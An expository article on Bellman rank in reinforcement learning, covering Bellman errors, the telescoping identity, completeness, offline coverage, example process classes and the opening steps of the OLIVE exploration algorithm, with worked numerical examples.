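# Bellman rank in reinforcement learning: from exploration with greedy policies to learning from logged data

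## Markov decision processes, value functions and Bellman errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, makes a sequence of decisions and learns from numerical rewards which decisions are good in the long run. Much of its theory uses value functions, which predict the total reward still to come. A learner can test a candidate value function by checking whether its prediction at one step equals the reward that follows plus its prediction at the next step. The difference is called the Bellman error, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

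Bellman rank measures how complicated Bellman errors are when a learner tests many candidate functions on the states that many different policies reach. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for agents that collect their own data. Logged data, such as hospital records or a shop's sales logs, comes from decisions people have already made, and applying Bellman rank to such data changes the definition, the proof and the guarantee. Both versions rely on a few definitions and one identity.

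### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A finite-horizon MDP has a set of states, a set of $K$ actions, and a horizon $H$, the number of decisions in one episode. An episode starts in a state $s_1$ drawn from a fixed distribution. At step $h$ the agent observes the state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h$ and moves to a new state $s_{h+1}$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

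The best action often depends on how much time is left, so Jiang and colleagues include the step number in the state. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) get the same effect by splitting the states into $H$ layers, with every transition leading from one layer to the next. Jiang and colleagues also scale rewards so that none is negative and an episode's total is at most 1.

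A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. We write $d^\pi_h(s)$ for the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ when following $\pi$ from the start, and $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability of being there and taking action $a$. This is the policy's state distribution, also called its occupancy, and every error below is a mean over some such distribution. The value of the policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average total reward per episode.

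The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ to the end of the episode if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation for a fixed policy,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + Q^\pi(s',\pi(s')) \mid s,a\,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and everything after step $H$ counts as zero. The optimal Q-function, $Q^\star$, gives the most that any policy could earn from $s$ after taking $a$. Its Bellman equation replaces the policy's next action with the best one:

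$$Q^\star(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q^\star(s',a') \mid s,a\,\right].$$

Any function $f(s,a)$ has a greedy policy $\pi_f$, which in every state takes the action that maximizes $f$. The greedy policy of $Q^\star$ is optimal. Replacing $Q^\star$ with $f$ on the right-hand side of the second equation gives the Bellman update of $f$, written $\mathcal{T}f$. $Q^\star$ is the only function that this update leaves unchanged. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the corresponding update is $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$.

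Much of the work on logged data uses a discounted version, in which episodes have no fixed end and a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The next-state term in both equations is then multiplied by $\gamma$, and a policy's state distribution is the mixture $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d^\pi_t$ over all time steps.

### Testing a candidate function

A learner could estimate every entry of $Q^\star$ separately if there were few states, but when states are camera images it has to generalise, because it may never see the same image twice. The learner usually searches for a good function in a value function class $F$, a set of $N$ candidates. Realizability is the assumption that $F$ contains the target function, which is $Q^\star$ for finding the best policy and $Q^\pi$ for evaluating a given policy $\pi$.

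Jiang and colleagues test candidates with the average Bellman error. For a function $f$, a policy $\pi$ and a step $h$ it is

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,f(s_h,a_h) - r_h - f(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\,\right],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the first $h-1$ actions and $\pi_f$ chooses the actions at steps $h$ and $h+1$. Because $\pi$ only brings the agent to the place where the test happens, it has the name roll-in policy. The result is a weighted sum of the errors of $f$ in single states, with the probabilities $d^\pi_h(s)$ as weights. For $Q^\star$ the error is zero in each state, hence zero under every roll-in policy.

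Something useful happens when the roll-in policy is $\pi_f$ itself. All $H$ average Bellman errors then refer to the same distribution of episodes, so they can go under one expectation:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_f,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(f(s_h,a_h) - f(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right].$$

In the first sum each prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except $f(s_1,a_1)$ and the prediction after the last step, which is zero. The second term is the value of $\pi_f$. Writing $J_f(\pi)$ for the mean of $f(s_1,\pi(s_1))$, the value that $f$ predicts for $\pi$ at the start, this gives the telescoping identity:

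$$J_f(\pi_f) - J(\pi_f) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_f,h).$$

Jiang and colleagues stress that this is an equality. Most earlier results of the kind were inequalities that used the worst error over all states. The improvement comes from comparing the true value of $\pi_f$ with the value $f$ predicts for it, not with the value of the best policy. One consequence is important later. If $f$ overestimates the value of its greedy policy by 0.5 over ten steps, then the average Bellman error along that policy is at least 0.05 at one or more steps. So if an agent runs $\pi_f$ and earns less on average than $f$ predicts, $f$ must be measurably wrong somewhere along the way.

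The identity also holds for a fixed target policy $\pi$ when $\pi$ chooses every action and $f$ is compared with $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. The error in the predicted value of $\pi$ is then the sum over steps $h$ of the mean of $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ under $d^\pi_h$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the discounted form, which replaces the sum with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

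However, a function can correctly predict its greedy policy's reward even when that policy is bad. Jiang and colleagues describe a process in which one action always earns 0 and the other always earns 1. A function that predicts 0 for both, with ties broken in favor of the action that earns 0, has zero average Bellman error under every roll-in policy. It correctly predicts that its greedy policy will earn nothing. A learner therefore needs a further reason to prefer functions that predict higher reward.

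### Signed and squared errors

Many older algorithms use the squared Bellman error, the mean of $(f - \mathcal{T}f)^2$ over the states and actions in the data. A process with two steps is enough to see how the two measures differ. From the start, the agent's action leads with equal probability to state W or state L. At the second step W pays 1 and L pays 0. Compare the true value function with a candidate that is too timid about both outcomes:

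| | True function | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction in W | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prediction in L | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average Bellman error, step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average Bellman error, step 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared Bellman error, both steps added | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Squared error from single transitions, both steps added | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The candidate is 0.25 too low in W and 0.25 too high in L. These signed errors cancel, so the average Bellman error is zero, while the average squared error is positive. The predicted value of the policy is still exactly right at 0.5, as the identity requires. But the cancellation depends on the mix of states. Suppose the start state has a second action that leads to L nine times in ten, and both functions give it a lower value than the first. Under a roll-in policy that takes this action, the candidate's average error at step 2 is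 $0.9 \times 0.25 - 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. A learner that relies on signed averages has to test candidates on enough different state distributions, and Bellman rank roughly bounds the number it needs.

The squared error can favour the wrong function when it is computed from logged data, even though it looks like the better test. The last row of the table shows this. Each logged transition has only one next state. For the true function, the prediction at the start is 0.5 and the value of the next state is either 1 or 0, so the squared gap is always 0.25. For the candidate, the next values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the squared gap at step 1 is 0.0625, and its errors at step 2 add another 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. A learner that minimised this quantity would therefore choose the candidate, and more data would not correct the mistake.

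This is the double-sampling problem. The mean squared error from single transitions equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the observed target (the reward plus the next value). In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves this formula for a smoothed Bellman update and points out that the variance term does not shrink as the dataset grows. Jiang and Xie explain that the noise term in ordinary regression is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which candidate has the lowest error. Here the noise depends on $f$, which gives flatter functions an undeserved advantage.

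Baird, who identified the problem in 1995, proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and multiplying the two errors. In the example, the product at the start averages to zero for both functions, as it should. But *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that most systems cannot supply such pairs, because they have no simulator and cannot be returned to the previous step. For example, a patient's record contains only one next visit after each visit.

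The average Bellman error avoids this problem because it involves no squaring. A single transition gives an unbiased estimate, provided that the state comes from the right distribution and the action from the right policy. The squared error also has a weakness beyond the difficulty of estimating it. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) found that it is a poor measure of a value function's accuracy and could not rank candidates even on data from the policy under evaluation. The telescoping identity helps explain this. The error in the predicted value is a signed sum of Bellman errors, so two functions with equal squared errors can differ greatly in how much of that sum cancels.

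### Bellman completeness

In 2008, Antos and co-authors proposed estimating the squared error from single transitions, under a stronger assumption, by estimating the noise and subtracting it. For each candidate $f$, the learner fits a second function $g$ that predicts the reward plus $f$'s next value from the current state and action. The error that remains with the best $g$ is noise. For the true function in the example, the best prediction of the next value at the start is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. Subtracting that from the measured 0.25 gives the correct answer of zero.

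The best possible $g$ is the Bellman update $\mathcal{T}f$, so the correction works only if the learner's second class contains it. Bellman completeness is the assumption that the second class contains $\mathcal{T}f$ for every $f$ in $F$. Some authors, including Liu and colleagues, use a separate set $G$ as the second class, and others use $F$ for both. According to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), the assumption goes back to Munos and Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, which runs a series of regressions, each with the update of the previous round's function as its target. If an update falls outside the class, the regression cannot return it. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the evaluation version of this procedure diverges even with unlimited data and a one-parameter linear class that contains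 the true function.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes realizability, which concerns the final answer, from completeness, which concerns the intermediate targets on the way to it. Enlarging the class preserves realizability, because adding functions never removes the true one. But each new function has its own Bellman update, which may lie outside the class, so a richer class can violate completeness even when a smaller one satisfied it, as Che (2025) observes in *A Tutorial*. Using a bigger model, the standard remedy for underfitting elsewhere in machine learning, may therefore make completeness harder to satisfy.

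### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the agent collects its own data by running any policy it chooses and observing the resulting episodes. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed before learning starts. Jiang and Xie give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as natural settings for offline learning, because their environments include people, who are hard to simulate accurately and could be hurt by an agent's early experiments. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the contrast as one between coverage the agent creates by exploring and coverage it inherits from whoever collected the data.

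Online and offline theory both measure success by sample complexity, the amount of data a method needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of its goal with probability at least $1-\delta$. Data is usually counted in episodes online and often in single transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ offline, with the state and action drawn from some data distribution $\mu$. Jiang and colleagues call a method sample-efficient if the number of episodes grows at most polynomially with the horizon, the number of actions, the Bellman rank and $\log N$. The number of states does not enter this bound, so the states can be images.

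The telescoping identity is far easier to use online than offline. An online agent can test $f$ by running $\pi_f$ and averaging the errors it observes. An offline learner has only the states reached by the behaviour policy, which is the policy that produced the data. Suppose that in the two-step example the behaviour policy picks each of the two starting actions half the time. It reaches W with probability 0.3 and L with probability 0.7, and the candidate's mean error over the logged second steps is 0.1. The identity requires the mean error under the target policy, which always takes the first action, and that mean is 0.

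The density ratio between the two policies corrects the mismatch. At each step it is the probability that the target policy visits a state and takes an action, divided by the same probability for the behaviour policy:

$$w_h(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}_h(s,a)}.$$

Here the ratio is 5/3 in W and 5/7 in L, and weighting the logged errors by these values brings their mean back to 0. The ratio is infinite wherever the target policy goes but the behaviour policy never does. Its largest value is the simplest coverage coefficient in offline guarantees.

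A related correction avoids state distributions and multiplies the ratios of action probabilities along a whole episode. In an example from Jiang and Xie, the process has one state and two actions, the behaviour policy chooses at random, and the target policy always takes the same action. The density ratio above never exceeds 2, but the product over a 20-step episode can exceed a million. However, the density ratio depends on the target policy's state distribution, and therefore on the dynamics of the process, which the learner does not know. The product needs only the action probabilities, which may be on record.

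## The original Bellman rank and the processes in which it is small

An online agent can avoid density ratios by running the policy it wants to evaluate. But a large class of candidates may give it far too many policies to run one by one. Bellman rank measures how many of them the agent has to run before it has seen every kind of mistake that the candidates make. A negative result motivates this measure by showing that, without further structure, an agent may have to run every policy.

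### Why realizability is not enough

In ordinary supervised learning with realizability, picking a good predictor from $N$ candidates takes on the order of $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so even an enormous class can be learned from relatively few examples. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that realizability gives no similar guarantee for sequential decisions. Jiang and colleagues restate the result for Markov decision processes, using a tree construction.

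The agent starts at the root and picks one of $K$ actions at each of $H$ steps, so each of the $K^H$ possible sequences of actions ends at its own leaf. Only the leaves pay anything. Each leaf pays 1 with probability $1/2$, except for a single good leaf, which pays 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. Moving the good leaf around gives $K^H$ different processes. The class $F$ contains the optimal value function of each one. For the process whose good leaf lies at the end of path $p$, that function is

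$$f_p(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1/2+\varepsilon & \text{if taking } a \text{ in } s \text{ keeps the agent on } p,\\ 1/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whichever process the agent faces, $F$ contains $Q^\star$, and $\log N$ is only $H\log K$. But the agent learns from $F$ only that one leaf is better than the rest, which it already knew. The states on the way down don't help either, because they only record the actions taken so far. The agent therefore faces a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler with $K^H$ slot machines, one of which is slightly more generous. By a standard result, a player who makes fewer than $K^H/(72\varepsilon^2)$ pulls can fail to name the best machine with probability at least $1/3$. With two actions, twenty steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is about 1.5 million episodes, while $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1,400. With forty steps, the bound is about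 1.5 trillion episodes.

The learner still needs on the order of $K^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes under a stronger assumption about the class. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) shows this by giving the learner a set of $K^{H-1}$ complete models of the process, one of them exactly right, and adapting the tree so that the models differ only in their last transition.

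Jiang and colleagues regard such processes as pathological and expect most real problems to be far more benign. The tree is such a bad case because each false $f_p$ overestimates the reward only at the end of its own $p$. An agent that has never gone there has no evidence against that candidate.

### The matrix of Bellman errors

For each step $h$, Jiang and colleagues arrange the average Bellman errors in an $N \times N$ matrix. In the lecture slides *Bellman Rank*, Jamieson draws this matrix with one row for each roll-in policy and one column for each candidate. The entry in row $f'$ and column $f$ is $\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h)$, the average Bellman error of $f$ at step $h$ when the agent follows the greedy policy of $f'$ up to that step.

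If $Q^\star$ is in the class, its column is zero in every matrix. Each diagonal entry is a candidate's average Bellman error under its own greedy policy. By the telescoping identity, the sum of the diagonal entries for $f$ over the $H$ matrices is therefore the amount by which $f$ overestimates the expected return of its greedy policy.

A matrix of rank $d$ has $d$ linearly independent rows, and every other row is a weighted sum of them. A candidate with zeros in those $d$ rows therefore has zeros in all $N$. So $d$ well-chosen roll-in policies can expose every candidate that any of the $N$ greedy policies could expose. Sun and colleagues similarly interpret the rank of a closely related matrix as the number of state distributions a learner needs to detect every wrong model.

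In the tree, this number is very large because the matrix for the last step has rank $K^{H-1}$. At that step, a false $f_p$ overestimates only if the agent arrives by taking the first $H-1$ actions of $p$. There are $K^{H-1}$ such action sequences, each with its own false candidates.

The formal definition uses vectors. A process and a class $F$ have Bellman rank $d$ if $d$ is the smallest dimension in which, for every step $h$, each candidate has a policy embedding $\nu_h$ and a function embedding $\xi_h$ such that

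$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \nu_h(f')_i\;\xi_h(f)_i \quad\text{and}\quad \|\nu_h(f')\|_2\,\|\xi_h(f)\|_2 \le \zeta$$

for all $f$ and $f'$ in $F$. The sum is the inner product of the two vectors, and the same $d$ has to serve for all $H$ matrices. The learner never needs to know the vectors themselves, which matter only for the analysis.

The number $\zeta$ is the norm parameter. Any finite matrix of rank $d$ can be factored into vectors with $d$ entries without it, but $\zeta$ matters because a learner with finite data can only tell whether an error exceeds some threshold. For example, two policies with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$ reach nearly the same states, but a candidate with embedding $(0, 50)$ has error 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second. If vectors can have very large norms, a candidate can appear accurate on many distributions and then have a large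 error on one that hardly differs from them. Bounding $\zeta$ limits how often this can happen. In the 2016 guarantee, the number of episodes grows only with $\log\zeta$, and $\zeta$ is $2\sqrt d$ in most of the examples below.

Real processes seldom have this structure exactly, so Jiang and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which each entry may differ from the inner product by at most $\eta$.

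For some processes, it matters which policy chooses the action at step $h$. In the 2016 definition, the candidate's own greedy policy chooses it, while in a later variant the roll-in policy does. Jamieson calls the 2016 version the V-Bellman rank and the variant the Q-Bellman rank. The two ranks can differ for the same process and class.

### A worked example

A process with two steps shows the definition at work. From the start, action L leads to a left state and action R to a right state, and neither pays anything. The left state then pays 0.8 on average and the right state 0.5, with no further choice to make. There are three candidates, written as their predictions for (left, right):

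- $f^\star = (0.8,\ 0.5)$, the true function,
- $f_a = (0.9,\ 0.5)$, which is too optimistic about the left state,
- $f_b = (0.8,\ 0.7)$, which is too optimistic about the right state.

Each candidate assigns the same two numbers to the actions L and R at the start. So at step 1 every prediction equals the candidate's own prediction one step later, and the reward in between is zero, so the matrix contains only zeros.

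At step 2 the roll-in policy matters. All three candidates rate L above R, so all three greedy policies go left, and every test takes place in the left state. There the predictions are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and the mean reward is 0.8:

| Roll-in policy | Error of $f^\star$ | Error of $f_a$ | Error of $f_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy of $f^\star$ (goes left) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Greedy policy of $f_a$ (goes left) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
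| Greedy policy of $f_b$ (goes left) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The three rows are identical, so the rank is 1. Each entry is the product of one number for the policy and one for the function, with $\nu_2 = 1$ for all three policies and $\xi_2 = 0$, $0.1$ and $0$ for the three functions. The Bellman rank is the larger of the two ranks, which is 1.

The mistake in $f_b$ does not appear in the matrix, although at 0.2 it is twice as large as the one in $f_a$. This does no harm if the goal is only to find a good policy, because the greedy policy of $f_b$ goes left, which is optimal, and its predicted value of 0.8 is correct.

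Adding a fourth candidate, $f_c = (0.8,\ 0.9)$, which prefers R, raises the rank to 2 without changing the process. The greedy policy of $f_c$ goes right, and in the right state the errors of the four candidates are $(0,\ 0,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$. In the left state they are $(0,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0)$, so the two rows are linearly independent. The definitions for logged data differ from this one because logged data from a policy that goes right would reveal the error of $f_b$ even without $f_c$ in the class.

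### Valid functions

Jiang and colleagues call a function $f$ in the class valid if $\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h)=0$ for every $f'$ in the class and every step $h$, which means that its column in the matrix for each step is zero. $Q^\star$ is valid in any Markov decision process whose class contains it. In the example with three candidates, $f_b$ is also valid. Once $f_c$ joins the class, $f_b$ is no longer valid, because the greedy policy of $f_c$ visits the right state.

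A class can contain a valid function without containing $Q^\star$, as $\{f_a, f_b\}$ does. The function $f_b$ passes both tests, and its greedy action is the best one. Requiring a valid function is therefore a weaker assumption than realizability, for two reasons. First, validity constrains a function only on average over states that the class's greedy policies reach. Second, as Jiang and colleagues observe, the definition uses only the greedy policy of $f$ and the value $f$ gives to that policy's action. A valid function has to predict the return of its own greedy policy correctly, but not the return of the best policy. Many functions can do that in the same process, while only $Q^\star$ satisfies the optimality equation in every state.

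The weaker assumption leads to a weaker goal. A valid function may still have a bad greedy policy, so Jiang and colleagues measure success against the highest value achieved by the greedy policy of any valid function in the class. This benchmark equals the optimal value if $Q^\star$ is in the class, but could be much lower otherwise.

### Processes with few states, factors or hidden states

The simplest case is the first step of a process, where no action has yet been taken. All roll-in policies therefore produce the same distribution of starting states, so all rows are equal and the rank is at most 1. Contextual bandits have only this one step, so their Bellman rank is at most 1, however many states there are.

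The bounds for later steps follow from the same kind of reasoning. The roll-in policy's actions before step $h$ can affect the test only by changing which state the agent is in. If that influence has to pass through a variable with $m$ possible values, then the test depends on the policy only through the probabilities of those $m$ values, so the rank is at most $m$.

In a tabular process, one with a manageable number of states, the variable is the state. Let $e_f(s)$ be the Bellman error of $f$ in the single state $s$, with the action that $f$ prefers. Then

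$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h) = \sum_{s} d^{\pi_{f'}}_h(s)\; e_f(s).$$

The policy embedding is the list of probabilities $d^{\pi_{f'}}_h(s)$, and the function embedding is the list of errors $e_f(s)$. Both have one entry per state, so $d$ is at most the number of states for any function class. The probabilities sum to 1 and each error is at most 2 in absolute value, which gives $\zeta = 2\sqrt d$. In the two-state example, the bound on the rank is 2, but the true rank is 1 because no greedy policy goes right. For the Q-Bellman rank, the roll-in policy also chooses the action, so the lists need one entry per state-action pair and the bound becomes the number of such pairs.

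#### Low-rank processes

A process can have millions of states and still move between them in a simple way. Suppose each transition happens in two stages: the current state and action determine the probabilities $p(k\mid s,a)$ of $m$ hidden factors, and the next state then depends only on which factor $k$ came up. A visitor's next page on a shopping site might depend on the current page only through one of ten topics of interest. In symbols,

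$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} p(k\mid s,a)\,q(s'\mid k).$$

The influence of the roll-in policy on step $h$ now has to pass through the factor drawn at the end of step $h-1$. Substituting this formula into the tabular sum and changing the order of summation gives

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_{f'}}_{h-1}}\big[p(k\mid s,a)\big]}_{\nu_h(f')_k}\;\underbrace{\sum_{s} q(s\mid k)\,e_f(s)}_{\xi_h(f)_k}.$$

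With ten topics the rank is at most 10, even if the site has a million pages.

The usual definition of a low-rank process is more general. It requires only that $P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\psi(s')\rangle$ for some vectors of length $m$, whose entries may be negative and need not be probabilities. The same calculation works, with the mean of $\phi(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$ as the policy embedding, but bounding $\zeta$ requires a separate argument. The formal statement by Jiang and colleagues assumes the version with probabilities. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (2022) shows that in the general version the V-Bellman rank is at most $m$, with a norm parameter that grows with $\sqrt m$ and the number of steps left. The general definition can allow a smaller $m$, because some matrices split into non-negative factors only in a dimension higher than their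 rank.

This argument does not require the learner to know $\phi$. This distinguishes low-rank processes from linear ones, in which the learner knows $\phi$ in advance. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), which studies learning under constraints, still treats the step from known to unknown features as the main added difficulty. The argument also depends on which of the two kinds of rank is used. If the roll-in policy also chose the action at step $h$, its influence would no longer pass through the factor alone, and the calculation above would fail. With a linear process and candidates that are linear in the known features, the Q-Bellman rank is small for a different reason: the Bellman error at step $h$ is itself linear in $\phi(s_h,a_h)$, so the mean of $\phi(s_h,a_h)$ serves as the policy embedding.

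Before 2016, researchers had used low-rank transitions to speed up planning in known processes, but according to Jiang and colleagues, no method could efficiently explore an unknown process with such transitions. Low-rank transitions also help with learning from logged data because, as Jiang and Xie note, they often make Bellman completeness hold for linear function classes.

#### Partially observed processes

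In many problems the agent does not see the state. For example, a robot in a building sees a camera image but not its position. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state $z_h$ produces each observation $o_h$ at random. To include such cases, Jiang and colleagues define Bellman rank for "contextual decision processes", a term from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In these processes the agent acts on a context, which can be the state, the whole history, the latest observation, or something in between, such as the last four frames of a video game.

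Suppose the candidates are memoryless, so that both the predictions and the actions depend only on the latest observation. The influence of the roll-in policy then has to pass through the hidden state:

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h) = \sum_{z} \Pr{}^{\pi_{f'}}(z_h = z)\;\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\!\left[f(o_h,a_h)-r_h-f(o_{h+1},a_{h+1})\mid z_h=z\right].$$

The rank is at most the number of hidden states, again with $\zeta=2\sqrt d$, regardless of the number of possible observations. A grid with 100 cells has rank at most 100 even if the agent sees it only as raw pixels. The formula requires memoryless candidates. If $f$ could depend on how the agent reached its position, the expected error given $z$ would still depend on the roll-in policy, and the formula would no longer split into two factors.

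Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove two lower bounds that show how rank and validity depend on each other. Both use partially observed processes with only two hidden states per step, in which the agent either is still on the one good path or has left it, and the observations do not reveal which. In both, learning takes on the order of $K^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the first, the candidates may use the whole history and the class contains $Q^\star$, so there is a valid function, but the rank is no longer bounded by the number of hidden states. In the second, the agent chooses among memoryless policies. The rank is then at most 2, but the function that predicts $1/2+\varepsilon$ along the good path is not valid, because it makes the same prediction for an agent that left the path long ago. So a low rank is of little use unless the class also contains a good valid function. In practice this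 restricts the positive result to partially observed problems in which the latest observation contains what the agent needs to predict reward, such as an image that always identifies a robot's position, even if the agent does not know how to read the position from it.

Bellman rank can also be small when there are many hidden states but few observations. For memoryless candidates, $d$ is then at most the square of the number of observations, times the number of actions, times the number of distinct reward levels. With 10 observations, 4 actions and 2 reward levels, this bound is 800. Jiang and colleagues use the bound to cover an older setting in which the learner has a map from a large state space to a small one, and the map keeps everything that $Q^\star$ depends on.

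### Predictive state representations and linear-quadratic control

A predictive state representation describes a partially observed system using the probabilities of future events that the agent could check, such as seeing a wall after turning left and then a door after moving forward, instead of hidden states. Each history gives a list of such probabilities, and the system's linear dimension $L$ is the dimension of the space these lists span. A POMDP's linear dimension is at most its number of hidden states and can be smaller. Jiang and colleagues bound the Bellman rank by $LK$ for memoryless candidates. The factor of $K$ appears because the policy embedding has a separate block for each action the agent might have taken just before the test. The result assumes a finite set of observations, and its bound on $\zeta$ also requires a representation with non-negative parameters.

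Linear-quadratic control is a classical engineering problem in which states and actions are vectors of real numbers. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the agent tries to keep a quadratic cost low. The best policy is linear in the state and its value function is quadratic, so it makes sense to use linear policies and quadratic value functions as candidates. The Bellman error of such a candidate is a quadratic function of the state $x$ plus a constant, and the mean of a quadratic function depends on the distribution of $x$ only through the means of the products $x_i x_j$. For a state with $n$ coordinates there are $n^2$ products, and the constant adds one more dimension:

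$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_{f'},h) = \sum_{i,j} M_f^{ij}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{f'}}[x_i x_j] + c_f, \qquad d \le n^2+1.$$

Here $M_f$ and $c_f$ depend only on the candidate. With four coordinates, the rank is at most 17, even though there are infinitely many states. The norm parameter grows exponentially with the horizon, but this is tolerable because the number of episodes depends on it only through its logarithm. A more serious limitation is that OLIVE, the learning algorithm in the 2016 paper, needs a finite set of actions, so the rank bound alone does not give a learning guarantee for this problem.

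### What the rank depends on

Bellman rank depends on both the process and the function class. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Algorithms for nonlinear function approximation*, describes it as a condition on how the function class interacts with the dynamics. The worst-case tree has Bellman rank 0 if the class contains only $Q^\star$, and any class of $N$ functions that includes $Q^\star$ has rank at most $N-1$, because the column for $Q^\star$ is zero. The bounds for tabular and low-rank processes hold for every class, but the other bounds require the candidate functions to be memoryless or quadratic.

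Adding a candidate adds a row and a column to each matrix, so the rank can go up but never down. The new row is also one more test for the existing candidates, and some of them may fail it. Enlarging the class can therefore help or hurt, as it could for Bellman completeness. A larger class is more likely to contain $Q^\star$, but ruling out its wrong candidates may take more roll-in policies.

Even when the Bellman rank is low, OLIVE has to go through the whole class of candidates, which is computationally infeasible for a class as large as the neural networks people use in practice.

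### Learnable processes with a high rank

A low Bellman rank is sufficient for efficient exploration, given a good valid function, but not necessary. Sun and colleagues show this with factored processes, in which the state consists of many variables and each depends on only a few others. Thirty yes-or-no variables make about a billion states. If each variable depends on two others, 9,600 parameters describe all the transitions for four actions and a horizon of ten. Learners that estimate those parameters had been known for decades to be efficient, but the Bellman rank of a factored process need not be small.

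Sun and colleagues' proof uses another tree with a secret path. The state records the agent's actions, and the last transition replaces every entry that differs from the secret path with a special mark. A learner that looks at the final state can work out the whole path after a single episode, because there are only two actions and the correct one at each marked entry is the one the agent did not take. A learner that sees each state only through the values its candidates assign to it cannot do this, because the values do not show where the marks are. They prove that every such learner needs a number of episodes exponential in the horizon, or else risks returning a policy that is worse than the best by more than half of the maximum reward. The result assumes that the candidates are only the optimal value functions of the possible models. A richer set of functions could reveal the marks. Their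 measure, the witness rank, compares the transitions that a model predicts with those that occur. It is never larger than the Bellman rank, and it is small for factored processes. However, the learner needs a class that contains a correct model of the whole environment, which is a strong requirement when states are camera images.

Bellman rank also counts every direction in full, however little it contributes. A process whose transitions split into infinitely many features can have infinite rank, even if a handful of them account for nearly all of the variation. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) proposed the Bellman eluder dimension to address this. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of roll-in distributions in which each one can reveal an error, above a chosen size, that the previous ones missed. A low Bellman rank guarantees a low Bellman eluder dimension, up to a logarithmic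 factor, but the converse is false. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) cites kernel reactive POMDPs, which are partially observed processes with infinitely many features, as a case covered by the Bellman eluder dimension but not by Bellman rank.

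## How low Bellman rank makes exploration efficient, and why the policies are greedy

When the Bellman rank is low, a few roll-in policies can expose every wrong candidate that any greedy policy could expose. The agent doesn't know in advance which policies those are, because it sees neither the matrix of Bellman errors nor the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues designed OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination) to find these policies.

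### The algorithm

OLIVE first observes a batch of starting states and uses them to estimate $J_f(\pi_f)$, the value that each candidate $f$ predicts for its own greedy policy. All $N$ candidates begin as survivors. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Choose the survivor $f_t$ with the highest predicted value.
2. Run its greedy policy $\pi_t$ for a batch of episodes and estimate the average Bellman error of $f_t$ at each of the $H$ steps.
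3. Add up these errors. By the telescoping identity, the sum is the amount by which $f_t$ overestimates the value of $\pi_t$. If it is close to zero or negative, stop and return $\pi_t$.
4. Otherwise, pick a step $h$ with a large error. At least one exists, because the sum is large.
5. Collect a second batch with $\pi_t$, but take a uniformly random action at step $h$.
6. Use this batch to estimate the error of every survivor at step $h$, and eliminate those whose error is above a threshold $\phi$ in absolute value.

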